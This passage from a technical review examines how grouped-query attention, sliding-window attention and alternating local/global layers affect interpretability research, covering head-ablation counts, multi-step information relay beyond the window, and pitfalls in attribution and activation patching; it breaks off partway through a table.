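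Hugging Face's Llama code makes the same copies with a function called `repeat_kv`. Developers have reused this function for other models, for example in the code change *update gqa impl*.

### Are circuits smaller in GQA models?

Sharing keys and values might make models easier to interpret. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that having fewer keys and values to examine makes attention heads easier to analyze. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, claims more strongly that GQA concentrates circuits into a few heads and that this matters more than a model's size.

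Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. There were three tasks:

- **Indirect objects.** The models completed sentences like the mango example. Venkatesh scored each head on 20 sentences and tested the resulting order of ablations on 500.
- **Induction.** The models completed 200 random sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appeared once and A then appeared again.
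- **Factual recall.** The models completed statements such as "The capital of France is", from a set of 493 facts. One version used the facts that each model knew, and the other used only the facts that all three models in a family knew.

For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the performance.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Each model's own facts | Shared facts |
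|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No induction found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, the counts are 22 ablations against 6 for induction and 50 against 1 for shared facts. (For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight ablations but its table gives one.) The most important heads in Qwen were also the same for both sets of facts, while in the two larger Pythia models they changed. Venkatesh concludes that a monitoring tool built on a GQA circuit would behave more consistently across inputs.

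In the two larger Qwen models, the damage came from layer 0, the first layer. Ablating all of its attention heads reduced factual accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model, but by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model. In the 1.5B model, ablating just one of the layer's two key-value heads reduced accuracy to 1.7%.

### What the counts measure

One ablation removes a single head in Pythia but appears to remove six or seven query heads in Qwen. Venkatesh writes that ablating one key-value head disables all the query heads that share it, and the results fit this. In each Qwen model, the five highest-scoring heads for indirect objects belong to one group and have consecutive numbers, as one would expect if every head in the group had received the same score.

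Counting query heads changes much of the comparison. For indirect objects, the Qwen ablations removed six or seven query heads and the Pythia ablations two to five. For facts that each model could recall, the count was four for Pythia-6.9B and seven for Qwen2.5-7B. The six ablations for induction in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have removed as many as 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. One query head in each Qwen group may have produced nearly all of the effect, in which case the circuits really are small, but ablating whole groups can't establish that.

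Comparing proportions gives a different answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 56 key-value heads, so six distinct ones would be 11% of them, whereas 22 of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads is 6%. The gap for shared facts holds whether we compare counts or proportions, since one of 56 heads is under 2% and 50 of 384 is 13%.

Xiao and colleagues faced the same question of units at long context. They gave each key-value head a trainable gate that mixes full attention with attention to only the first and most recent tokens, then trained the gates on recalling passages hidden in long texts. Llama-2-7B, whose query heads don't share key-value heads, kept about the same accuracy on a retrieval test with full attention in 25% of its heads. A Llama-3-8B model, with four query heads per key-value head, needed full attention in 50%.

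That is 256 key-value heads in Llama-2-7B and 128 in the Llama-3 model, but those 128 serve 512 query heads, twice as many as the 256 in Llama-2-7B serve. A group has to keep its full cache if any of its query heads needs distant tokens. If one in six query heads needed them and these heads were scattered at random, about half of the groups of four would contain at least one. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that more query heads in the Llama-3 model read from far back.

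### Whether sharing is the cause

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models trained with and without it. In the test, the Pythia models completed statements while the Qwen models answered questions, and there were 84 shared facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen.

The models were also oddly weak at identifying indirect objects. Their average logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 in the much smaller GPT-2 small. Because the models' preference for the right name was so small to begin with, modest disturbances could remove 80% of it.

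The bottleneck in layer 0 may reflect general damage to the model. Every later layer reads a residual stream that includes layer 0's output, so a large error there can disrupt almost any computation. In both of the larger Qwen models, the same key-value head in layer 0 ranked highest for indirect objects and for factual recall, two tasks with little in common, as one would expect if removing that head broke the whole model. General damage would also explain why the top head was the same for easy and hard facts.

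Venkatesh's controls don't show whether the layer-0 head is specific to names or facts. Ablating random heads in the middle layers did no harm, which shows only that the damage depends on where the ablation is. Ablating the top head in Qwen2.5-1.5B took the logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, so the wrong name ended up with the higher logit. That looks more specific than a collapse to zero, but a badly damaged model might give "John" the higher logit simply because it appears twice. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation would be an easy way to check for such damage.

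Other studies of induction have had mixed results. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that three heads in Pythia 1B were necessary for induction on synthetic sequences, and that ablating random heads from the same layers did no harm. Pythia 1B uses ordinary multi-head attention, so a small induction circuit doesn't require heads to share keys and values.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports the opposite view of multi-head models. Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit models got from repeated text, with the lowest figure in GPT-2-large. In Pythia-2.8B, the group of heads associated with induction contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. But ablating a control set of heads from the same layers, about half of which were also in the group, removed 90.5% of the benefit, so ablations that large are weak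 evidence about any particular head. Estimates for multi-head models range from three heads to several hundred depending on the method, a much larger difference than the one between 22 and 6.

GQA does not always concentrate induction heads in one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses GQA, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identified induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five of a model's induction heads in a single layer, but that model uses multi-head latent attention, a related design that computes keys and values from one compressed vector. The paper proposes that the compression forces the heads into one layer. This is still a hypothesis, because the paper compared its results with earlier findings about other models, not with a matched model.

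*Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) is the closest thing to a matched comparison, though it measured performance rather than circuits. It trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with different numbers of heads and found that adding query heads improved prediction more than adding the same number of key-value heads. This suggests that query heads contribute separately to prediction even when they share keys and values, which is a reason not to treat a group as one head by default.

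Sharing keys and values across query heads probably changes what an ablation removes, and it may concentrate factual recall, but the evidence that GQA itself makes circuits smaller is weak. None of the evidence concerns long prompts. Venkatesh's indirect object sentences are about 15 tokens long, and the factual statements are shorter.

GQA works the same way at any context length. Query head 5 in Llama 3.1 8B uses key-value head 1 whether the prompt has 14 tokens or 100,000, and the cache is a quarter of its unshared size in both cases. The difference between GPT-2 and newer models in how heads share keys and values is therefore architectural, and researchers can study it with short prompts. They may not need to train a new model from scratch. *Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (2024) describes an existing way to convert a multi-head model to GQA by averaging the keys and values within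 each group. Researchers could convert Pythia-1.4B this way, train it further to restore its performance, and compare how many query heads and key-value heads are involved in the mango sentence before and after.

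## Sliding-window attention and information that travels in several steps

Sharing keys and values makes each token's entry in the KV cache smaller, but the cache still grows with every token. Sliding-window attention stops this growth by having each token attend only to the latest $W$ positions, including its own, so software can delete older entries. Information from further back can still reach a token through the tokens in between, but it is harder to trace.

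### The window mask and the rolling cache

A window adds a lower limit to the causal mask:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=\max(1,\,i-W+1)}^{i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad i-W+1 \le j \le i,$$

and the weight on every earlier position is zero. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, describe a model with $W = 4{,}096$ in all 32 layers. Its 5,000th token can attend to tokens 905 to 5,000.

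The model stores keys and values in a rolling cache with $W$ slots. Position $i$ uses slot $i \bmod W$, so token 4,098 overwrites token 2. Mistral 7B has the same number and size of key-value heads as Llama 3.1 8B and also needs 128 KiB per token, but its cache stops growing at 512 MiB. Storing all 32,768 tokens would take 4 GiB, eight times as much, which matches the saving Jiang and colleagues report at that length.

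The window also reduces computation. For $n \ge W$ tokens, a head computes $nW - W(W-1)/2$ attention weights. At 16,384 tokens, that is 59 million weights, compared with 134 million with full attention. Jiang and colleagues measured a twofold speedup at about that length. At 100,000 tokens, the head would compute about a twelfth as many weights as with full attention.

In *RATTENTION*, Wang, Lan and colleagues call a window of 4,096 tokens a conservative choice because it performs much like full attention but saves little on short texts. Smaller windows save more, but they may make the model worse.

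### Which Mistral models have a window

Mistral AI soon abandoned the design. Its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists three changes from version 0.1: a longer context, a new setting for the position encoding, and no sliding-window attention. "Mistral 7B" can therefore mean a model with or without sliding-window attention, and both have the same numbers of layers and heads, so a long-context study has to specify the version.

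| Model | Released | Context limit | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2023 | 8K | 4,096 tokens in every layer |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 2023 | 32K | None |
| Ministral 8B | 2024 | 128K | In some layers |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 256K | Probably none |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2026 | 256K | Probably none |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1M | Not stated |

The evidence for the last three rows is thinner. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* mentions no window, and its instructions for running the model select software for multi-head latent attention, which doesn't limit how far back a token can attend. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives the context limit but not the type of attention. A specification sheet from ApX, a third-party site, points to latent attention there too, but it also lists absolute position embeddings next to a RoPE setting, so it may be unreliable.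 For Large 4, Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cites Mistral's documentation for the million-token limit but doesn't describe the attention.

Sliding-window attention in every layer is therefore mostly a feature of one early model. It is still worth understanding on its own, because the local layers of newer models, including Gemma, use the same mask.

### Prompts that fit inside the window

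If a prompt has at most $W$ tokens, the window has no effect. For any position $i \le W$, the window's lower limit $i-W+1$ is 1 or less, so the window excludes no tokens that the causal mask allows. The first layer therefore has the same attention weights and outputs as with full attention. The second layer then receives the same inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the logits are also the same.

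Anything a researcher computes from the model is then also the same, including gradients, ablations, patching effects and attribution graphs. Researchers therefore can't learn anything about Mistral 7B's window from the fourteen-token mango sentence, or even from a 4,000-token prompt. The first difference appears at token 4,097, which can't attend to token 1. Generated tokens count towards the limit, so a 4,000-token prompt with a 400-token answer crosses it partway through the answer.

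The equivalence holds for a fixed set of parameters. Training a model with a window may well produce different parameters from training it without one. Studies on short prompts could detect that difference, but they can't show how the model behaves once the window excludes earlier tokens.

### How far information can travel

A token outside the window can still affect the output. Suppose token A lies 3,000 positions before token B, and B lies 3,000 positions before token C. In one layer, B can copy information from A into its residual stream. In a later layer, C can get that information by attending to B, even though A is 6,000 positions back, too far for C to attend to directly.

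DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the greatest distance that such relays can cover. Let $R_\ell$ be the reach after $\ell$ layers. Before any attention, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, so $R_0 = 0$. A window of $W$ positions spans $W-1$ steps from its newest position to its oldest, and each layer can add one such span:

$$R_{\ell+1} = R_\ell + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1).$$

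For Mistral 7B this gives $32 \times 4{,}095 = 131{,}040$ tokens. Jiang and colleagues state a theoretical span of about 131K, which they get from the simpler product $LW$. Turning the formula round, information needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{d}{W-1} \right\rceil$$

layers to cover a distance $d$. Covering 10,000 tokens takes three layers with Mistral 7B's window and ten with a window of 1,024. The steps have to happen in order, so a head in layer 16 can use only relays from the first 15 layers.

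The reach of 131,040 tokens is about sixteen times the 8,192-token context length that Jiang and colleagues list for the model. Within that context length, information can travel from any token to any later one in at most three steps. Neither figure shows whether the model relays information this way.

We can lengthen the running example by inserting 5,988 tokens of text that mentions neither person between "After Mary and John went to the store," and "John gave a mango to". "Mary" stays at position 2, and the final "to" moves to position 6,002. If Mistral 7B had the same circuit as GPT-2 small, the previous token heads would still work, and so would the S-inhibition heads, which attend only four tokens back, to the second "John". But the duplicate token heads and induction heads couldn't attend from the second "John" to the start of the text, and the name movers couldn't attend to "Mary".

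Some token among the 5,988 would have to relay the names. All of those tokens come before the clause that calls for a name, and the causal mask prevents their states from depending on that clause. A relay therefore has to copy the names in advance, along with anything else from the opening that might matter later, whereas a name mover with full attention can fetch the name when it is needed.

### Xiao's argument that stacked windows can't see far

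The *effective* reach is how far back a token can be and still noticeably affect the output. It can be much shorter than the theoretical maximum of $L(W-1)$. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) argues that this empirical distance is crucial to whether a model can handle texts longer than those it was trained on.

In MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao, the first author of *DuoAttention*, argues mathematically that effective reach is proportional to the window size $W$ and doesn't increase with the number of layers. Two later texts set out the derivation: leonericsson's *what i've been reading* (2025) and *LT2* (2026), a paper on models that run the same layers several times.

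Let $P_\ell(d)$ be the share of a token's state after $\ell$ layers that comes from the input $d$ positions back. The argument assumes that every token spreads its attention evenly, giving each position in the window a weight of $1/W$. Leaving out the residual connection for the moment, each layer averages the shares from the layer below:

$$P_\ell(d) = \frac{P_{\ell-1}(d) + P_{\ell-1}(d-1) + \dots + P_{\ell-1}(d-W+1)}{W}.$$

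Each layer therefore moves influence by a random distance between 0 and $W-1$. After many layers, the total distance roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $0.29\,W\sqrt{L}$. Xiao takes twice this standard deviation as the effective range, which would be about 13,400 tokens in Mistral 7B, a tenth of the model's reach.

This step is weak because $0.58\,W\sqrt{L}$ measures the width of the distribution, not how far back it lies. *LT2* gives the centre as $L(W-1)/2$, which grows in proportion to depth. In Mistral 7B the centre would be 65,520 tokens back, and the most recent text would have almost no influence. No usable language model behaves like that. The calculation does illustrate dilution, though, because each layer averages a token's contribution with thousands of others, so any one token's share becomes very small.

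The second part of the argument puts the residual connection back, as a weighted average of a token's previous state and what attention adds:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \alpha\, h_i^{(\ell-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Attn}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)_i.$$

Both texts put $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 0.99, so a layer leaves most of the state unchanged. Information that comes from a distance $d$ has to pass through attention at least $\lceil d/W \rceil$ times, and each pass multiplies it by $1-\alpha$. This leads to the bound

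$$P_L(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W \rceil}.$$

If we ignore influence below 1%, the limit is about $1.5W$ for $\alpha = 0.95$ and $2W$ for $\alpha = 0.9$, regardless of depth. In Mistral 7B, that is 6,300 to 8,200 tokens.

Neither text shows that the constant $C$ is independent of depth, and counting the possible routes suggests that it isn't. In a model with 32 layers and $\alpha = 0.95$, a route that goes through attention in two particular layers and through the residual connection in the other 30 has a weight of $0.05^2 \times 0.95^{30}$, or about 0.0005. But there are 496 ways to choose the two layers, so two-step routes together supply 27% of the final state. Under Xiao's assumptions, about 16% of the influence in a 32-layer model comes from more than 1.5 windows back, compared with about 1.4% in a 10-layer model. Depth therefore extends the range, but the range is still short compared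 with the 32-layer model's reach of nearly 32 windows, since less than 1% of the influence comes from more than three windows back.

The assumption of even attention matters more. It gives each token in Mistral 7B's window a weight of 0.0002. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, and three consecutive steps at that weight would preserve about a fifth of the signal. Heads that have learned to pick out particular tokens can therefore relay information far better than even attention would.

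The residual weight is also hard to interpret. It describes the average share of a token's vector that attention replaces, but a later head may respond strongly to a small component of that vector and ignore the rest. Whether a 1% share is enough could therefore depend on the head that reads it.

Other papers are divided on how depth affects range. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) accepts that effective reach grows much more slowly than $LW$, and compares this to image networks, whose effective range is only a small part of their theoretical range. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that causal masks bias deep networks towards early tokens, because later layers attend to states that already contain information from those tokens. It derives similar results for sliding windows. Both lines of theory concern average influence, so they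 can't show whether a trained model passes on a particular fact.

### Testing recall after a token has left the cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested this directly. They gave five models a rolling cache of 512 tokens, without any further training, and asked for a secret code from earlier in the text. The models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral 7B v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They compared three conditions:

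- **Rolling cache.** The model reads the whole prompt in order but keeps only the newest 512 positions. The stored keys and values stay as they were when the model computed them.
- **Last window.** The model receives only the final 512 tokens and computes everything from scratch, so nothing from earlier text can reach the answer.
- **Full prompt.** The model reads everything with its normal attention, which checks that it can do the task.

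In the first two conditions, the final token can attend to nearly the same positions. If the rolling cache does better, the extra information must have come from the stored states, because the model computed them while it could still attend to older text.

In the first experiment, the prompt began "The secret code is:" and gave a one-token code, followed by filler and a question. DeLise and Cromelin compared the logits of four candidate codes, so guessing would score 25%. They varied the offset, which is the number of positions by which the code preceded the start of the final 512 tokens. The cache drops a token only after the next one has used it, so the final token can still attend to the code at offset +1. All five models scored 100% at that offset, while the last-window condition averaged 24.4%.

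From offset +2 onwards, the final token can't attend to the code. A second experiment used a longer introduction, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", and offsets up to +10. The table gives the accuracy with the rolling cache.

| Model | Short introduction, +2 | Long introduction, +2 | Long introduction, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
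| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Mistral and Glimmer clearly used information from a token they could no longer attend to. However, the test at +2 is easy because only the final token is cut off from the code. A model could look up the code while processing the earlier tokens of the question and pass it on in one more step. At +10, the last nine tokens are cut off, which is most of the question, so Llama's sharper decline there is informative.

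The third experiment required advance copying. The prompt said that the secret would be the value after a marker such as "<Q3>". The marker and the code appeared 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later, followed by more filler. When the first stretch of filler was 32 to 256 tokens long, no token of the question could attend to the code.

| | Instruction to marker: under 512 tokens | Instruction to marker: 512 tokens or more |
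|---|---|---|
| Code still in the cache | Four of the five models accurate, Qwen2.5-3B weaker | Mistral and Glimmer accurate, the others worse |
| Code gone | Glimmer 95.4%, Mistral 54.2% | Glimmer 62.9%, Mistral 39.9%, the others near chance |

When Mistral could not attend to the code and the instruction was at least 512 tokens before the marker, it answered correctly two times in five. This is better than chance but far below its accuracy when it can attend to the code. A context limit that relied on information travelling in several steps would therefore be misleading.

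The distances are also short. At the largest offset, the code is 767 tokens before the final token. Each step can cover 512 tokens in this setup, so information from the code can reach the final token in two steps, and information from the instruction can reach the marker in at most three. The code's distance is 1.5 times the size of the cache, which is at the limit Xiao's argument gives for $\alpha = 0.95$. So these results don't refute that argument, and they don't show whether a model can carry a fact through the ten steps that 10,000 tokens would take with a window of 1,024.

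The scoring may make the task easier than it looks. The prompt contains the correct code but doesn't list the other candidates. If they appear nowhere else in the prompt, a model could score well just by favouring a token that does. In the second experiment, the last-window condition averaged 40.2% when the code was present but its whole introduction was missing, so the code's presence alone seems to help. A prompt with several codes, only one of them the secret, would test whether the relay also preserves what the code is for.

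### Whether training with a window teaches relaying

Mistral 7B v0.1 and Muse Glimmer, the two models that did best, both normally use sliding windows, although Glimmer also has full attention in every fourth layer. Llama 3.1 has no windows, and the tested Qwen models have theirs switched off. A model trained with windows would plausibly learn to pass information along, because its windowed layers have no other way to use distant text.

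DeLise and Cromelin call the association only suggestive. The models differ in size, training data, architecture and numerical precision, and Glimmer is by far the largest. They propose training matched models with and without a rolling cache. Until someone does that, size is an obvious alternative explanation for Glimmer's scores, though it can't explain why Mistral 7B did better than the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B.

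The test conditions were also more familiar to some models than to others. A rolling cache discards the first tokens of the text, which serve as attention sinks, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) notes that models can fail badly without them. Some of the decline in Llama and Qwen may therefore be a general disruption from losing these tokens. All five models were perfect at offset +1, so the disruption can't have been severe there, but in the third experiment the models processed hundreds of tokens after losing the start of the text. The setup was also unusual for Mistral and Glimmer, because a 512-token window is an eighth of Mistral's usual window, and the experiment cut Glimmer's full-attention layers to 512 tokens as well.

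*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* provides indirect support. It trained a model that combines sliding-window layers with recurrent layers, and found that larger windows made long-context performance worse because the model relied on the window and its recurrent memory was trained less well. A narrow window can therefore lead a model to use another route for distant information. In that model the route was a recurrent layer built for the purpose, so the finding may not apply to models that have only attention.

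All of DeLise and Cromelin's evidence is behavioural. A right answer shows that some usable trace of the code remained in the cache, but not which token, layer or head held it. The model may also fail to use a trace that is still in the cache, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the trace was gone.

### What this does to attribution

In the stretched mango sentence, the final "to" places no attention on "Mary" in any head of any layer, so an attention map would show no connection between the answer and its source. If the name movers still worked, the map would show them attending to some token in the middle of the filler, possibly a comma, and nothing in the text would explain why that token mattered.

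Credit may also be divided among so many routes that each receives very little. Information can cover the 6,000 tokens in two steps, through any of 2,191 intermediate positions and any of 496 pairs of layers. That makes more than a million two-step routes before counting heads or longer routes. Full attention would also offer a direct connection in each of the 32 layers. A trained model probably concentrates the information in far fewer routes, but no study has measured how few. If the information is spread across many weak connections, a method that discards weak connections could discard all of them and wrongly report that "Mary" had no influence.

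The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have a different problem, which is that one edge can combine several routes. Because attention weights are held fixed, an edge adds up the effects of every route between two features that passes only through attention and the residual stream, including routes with several attention steps. A graph could therefore connect "Mary" directly to the output with the correct total effect and still not show which intermediate tokens carried the name.

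The result of activation patching also depends on when the patch is made. Suppose a researcher lets the model read the text up to the final "to", then replaces the stored key and value for "Mary" with those for "Anna", and computes the last token. The edit has exactly zero effect, because the last token can't attend to position 2 and any copies of the name in later tokens are unchanged. In a real rolling cache, the edit would change the wrong token, since slot 2 now holds position 4,098.

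With full attention, the same late patch would change what the last token reads at "Mary", but it would still miss copies of that information in other tokens, so it measures only the direct effect. To measure the total effect, the researcher has to make the change at position 2 and recompute everything that follows. This takes more computation than the comparison with identical text in front of both sentences, where the software could reuse that text's cache. Here the filler comes after the changed name, so its states may differ between runs.

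If the software backpropagates through the whole text, the gradient at the embedding of "Mary" includes the influence that passes through every relay. If it treats the cached keys and values as constants to save memory, the gradient at "Mary" is zero.

Sliding windows help researchers trace information, because no step can cover more than 4,095 positions and so no route can skip a block of 4,095 consecutive tokens. In the stretched example, everything that the final token receives from "Mary" must pass through positions 1,000 to 5,094, all of which are filler. A researcher could run the text with "Anna" in place of "Mary", save the keys and values at those positions in every layer, and patch them into the original run. If the answer depends on the name at the start, it should change to "Anna". Patching smaller blocks or fewer layers would then narrow down where the model stores the name.

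DeLise and Cromelin recommend interventions on the stored states as a next step, and this would be one such intervention. It works only if every layer uses a sliding window, because a single layer with full attention lets information bypass the block.

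## Alternating local and global layers

Most current models with sliding windows keep full attention in a minority of their layers. In these global layers, a token can attend to any earlier token. In the local layers, it can attend only to recent tokens, which takes little compute. A head in a local layer therefore can't attend to distant text in a long prompt, but this limit has no effect when the whole prompt fits within the window.

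### Layer patterns in Gemma, Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

| Model | Layers | Global layers | Local to global | What a local layer can read | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 26 to 46 | Half | 1:1 | Latest 4,096 tokens | 8K |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8 | 5:1 | Latest 1,024 | 128K |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 10 | 5:1 | Latest 1,024 | 128K |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 35 | 7 | 4:1 | Latest 512 | 128K |
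| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 7 | 5:1 | Latest 512 | 128K |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 8 | 5:1 | Latest 1,024 | 256K |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 5 | 5:1 | Latest 1,024 | 256K |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 10 | 5:1 | Latest 1,024 | 256K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48 | 12 | 3:1 | Its own chunk of 8,192 | 10M |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 13 | 3:1 | Latest 2,048 | At least 128K |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the ratios of local to global layers for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and specifies that Gemma 3 starts with a local layer. Gemma 3 27B ends with two local layers because it has 62 layers and the pattern repeats every six. Gemma 4 always ends with a global layer, according to Google DeepMind's model card. The limit for Muse Glimmer is a lower bound, based on a benchmark score at 128K tokens that Hugging Face reports.

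Llama 4's local layers work differently from the others. They divide the text into fixed chunks, and position $i$ can attend to an earlier position $j$ only if

$$\lceil i/8192 \rceil = \lceil j/8192 \rceil.$$

In a local layer, token 8,192 can attend to the whole first chunk, but token 8,193 begins the second chunk and can attend only to itself, so even a head that attends to the preceding token fails there. Adding more local layers doesn't help, because everything a token receives from earlier chunks comes through the 12 global layers. Moving a sentence by a few tokens can therefore change which heads can process it, which doesn't happen with a sliding window.

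### Gemma 3's ablations of ratio and window size

Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 3 pattern by training text-only models with different ratios of local to global layers and different window sizes, then comparing their perplexity on a validation set. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Changing the ratio barely affected perplexity, even with seven local layers per global layer. Making the windows much smaller also didn't notably change perplexity in two models with 2 billion parameters, one with one local layer per global layer and the other with three. Google DeepMind charts these differences but gives no exact perplexity values in the text.

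The memory savings were large. At a context of 32K tokens, the KV cache of a 2B model with full attention in every layer added an overhead of 60%. Three local layers per global layer and a window of 1,024 reduced this to less than 15%. If every layer stores equally large keys and values, a model with $r$ local layers per global layer stores this share of a full cache at $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{n + rW}{(r+1)\,n}.$$

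This gives 27% for the 2B model, or an overhead of about 16%, slightly more than the reported figure. Gemma 3 12B would store 17% of a full cache at 128K tokens. Gemma 2's pattern would store 75% of a full cache at 8K tokens, so it saves much less at the lengths Gemma 2 supports.

In a very long context, the global layers use nearly all the remaining memory. With the dimensions Bainsla lists for Gemma 4 31B and two bytes per number, the 50 local layers need 800 MiB at any length beyond the window. The ten global layers need 20 GiB at 256K tokens if the software stores keys and values separately. Shrinking the window further would save very little, but deriving keys and values from one projection, as Gemma 4 does in its global layers, can save several gigabytes.

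The perplexity results are weak evidence about retrieval from distant text, because a model could lose this ability completely and its perplexity would barely change. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on something outside the local window, and that failing to retrieve it raises the error on that token by 5 nats (a unit of prediction error). The average error would rise by 0.005 nats and perplexity by only 0.5%.

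Gemma 4 31B did far better than Gemma 3 27B on the MRCR retrieval test with the same 5:1 ratio and window, so the 5:1 pattern doesn't seem to have caused Gemma 3's weaker result. The two models differ in training, position encoding and the use of a reasoning mode, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

### Following a name across 50,000 tokens

Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers with 16 attention heads each. Counting from 0, layers 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47 are global. Only the 128 heads in those layers, out of 768 in total, can attend to a token more than 1,023 positions back.

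Suppose 49,988 tokens of unrelated text separate "After Mary and John went to the store," from "John gave a mango to". "Mary" is at position 2, the second "John" at position 49,998 and the final "to" at position 50,002.

Layers 0 to 4 are local, and each can move information at most 1,023 positions, so together they can move it at most 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 positions. After layer 4, information about "Mary" may have spread from position 2 as far as position 5,117. The state of the final "to" depends only on positions 44,887 and later, so it contains no information about "Mary" yet.

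In layer 5, a head can attend from the final "to" directly to "Mary", or to any token near the start that already holds a copy of the name. Tokens in the filler can also copy the name in this layer. Layers 6 to 10 can then move whatever layer 5 copied up to 5,115 positions further towards the end of the text. For example, if the token at position 47,000 copied the name in layer 5, local heads could pass it to the final "to" in three steps.

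The next direct connection is in layer 11, and the cycle repeats up to layer 47. Layer 47 is the last attention layer, so a name fetched there can affect the next word only if the final "to" token fetches it.

The 40 local layers together reach 40,920 positions, which is too few to cover the whole distance, so every route from "Mary" to the answer must include attention in at least one global layer. If a researcher limited the global layers to 1,024 tokens as well, the reach would be 48 × 1,023 = 49,104 positions, still too few, and the name would have exactly zero effect on the answer.

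This lets a researcher test which global layers a fact passes through. The researcher could limit all eight global layers to the local window, then restore full attention in one layer at a time. If no single layer brought the answer back, the researcher could try the 28 possible pairs, for 36 runs in total. Every layer should keep access to position 1, because models can fail when they lose the attention sink at the start of the text. Position 1 comes before "Mary", so the causal mask prevents it from holding a copy of the name, and keeping it visible doesn't weaken the test. Limiting the global layers would also cut off the rest of the distant text, so the researcher would need a control prompt with the names near the end to check that the model still works.

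### Misplaced credit

When two heads move a name in sequence, attribution can easily identify only the second. Suppose a global head copies "Mary" to a token in the final paragraph, and a local head then copies it from there to the final "to". Patching heads only at the final position would find the local head and miss the global one.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a similar arrangement in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features related to Zambia into the state at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The later head was evidently responding to information that the earlier head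 had written at "a", which the tokens alone would not have revealed. The example shows that models do combine heads in this way, but it doesn't show that they do so across 50,000 tokens.

Shortening the prompt can also change which layers can attend to a given token. An input attribution method might delete the filler to test whether it affects the answer. This also brings "Mary" within 12 positions of the final "to", so all 768 heads can attend to it from there. If the answer doesn't change, the filler isn't necessary for it, but the model could have used different heads to reach it.

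An experiment with Gemma 4 12B shows that access to distant text in local layers can affect the output. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) describes a way to save memory by keeping only some entries of the KV cache and packing them together. The local window is then measured in packed entries, so local layers can attend to text that was originally too far away. When the retained text was more than 1,024 tokens away in the original prompt, the model's top prediction with the packed cache matched its ordinary top prediction much less often, and the largest difference in logits grew about tenfold. Deleting text from a prompt is a bigger change than packing the cache, because the model also recomputes the states of the remaining tokens.

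### Which steps of a circuit can be local

If Gemma 3 12B used the same circuit as GPT-2 small for the long mango prompt, some of the circuit's steps could happen only in global layers because of the window.

| Step | Distance | Possible layers | Earliest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads, from "went" to the first "John" | 1 | Any | 0 |
| Duplicate token heads, from the second "John" to the first | 49,994 | Global | 5 |
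| Induction heads, from the second "John" to "went" | 49,993 | Global | 5 |
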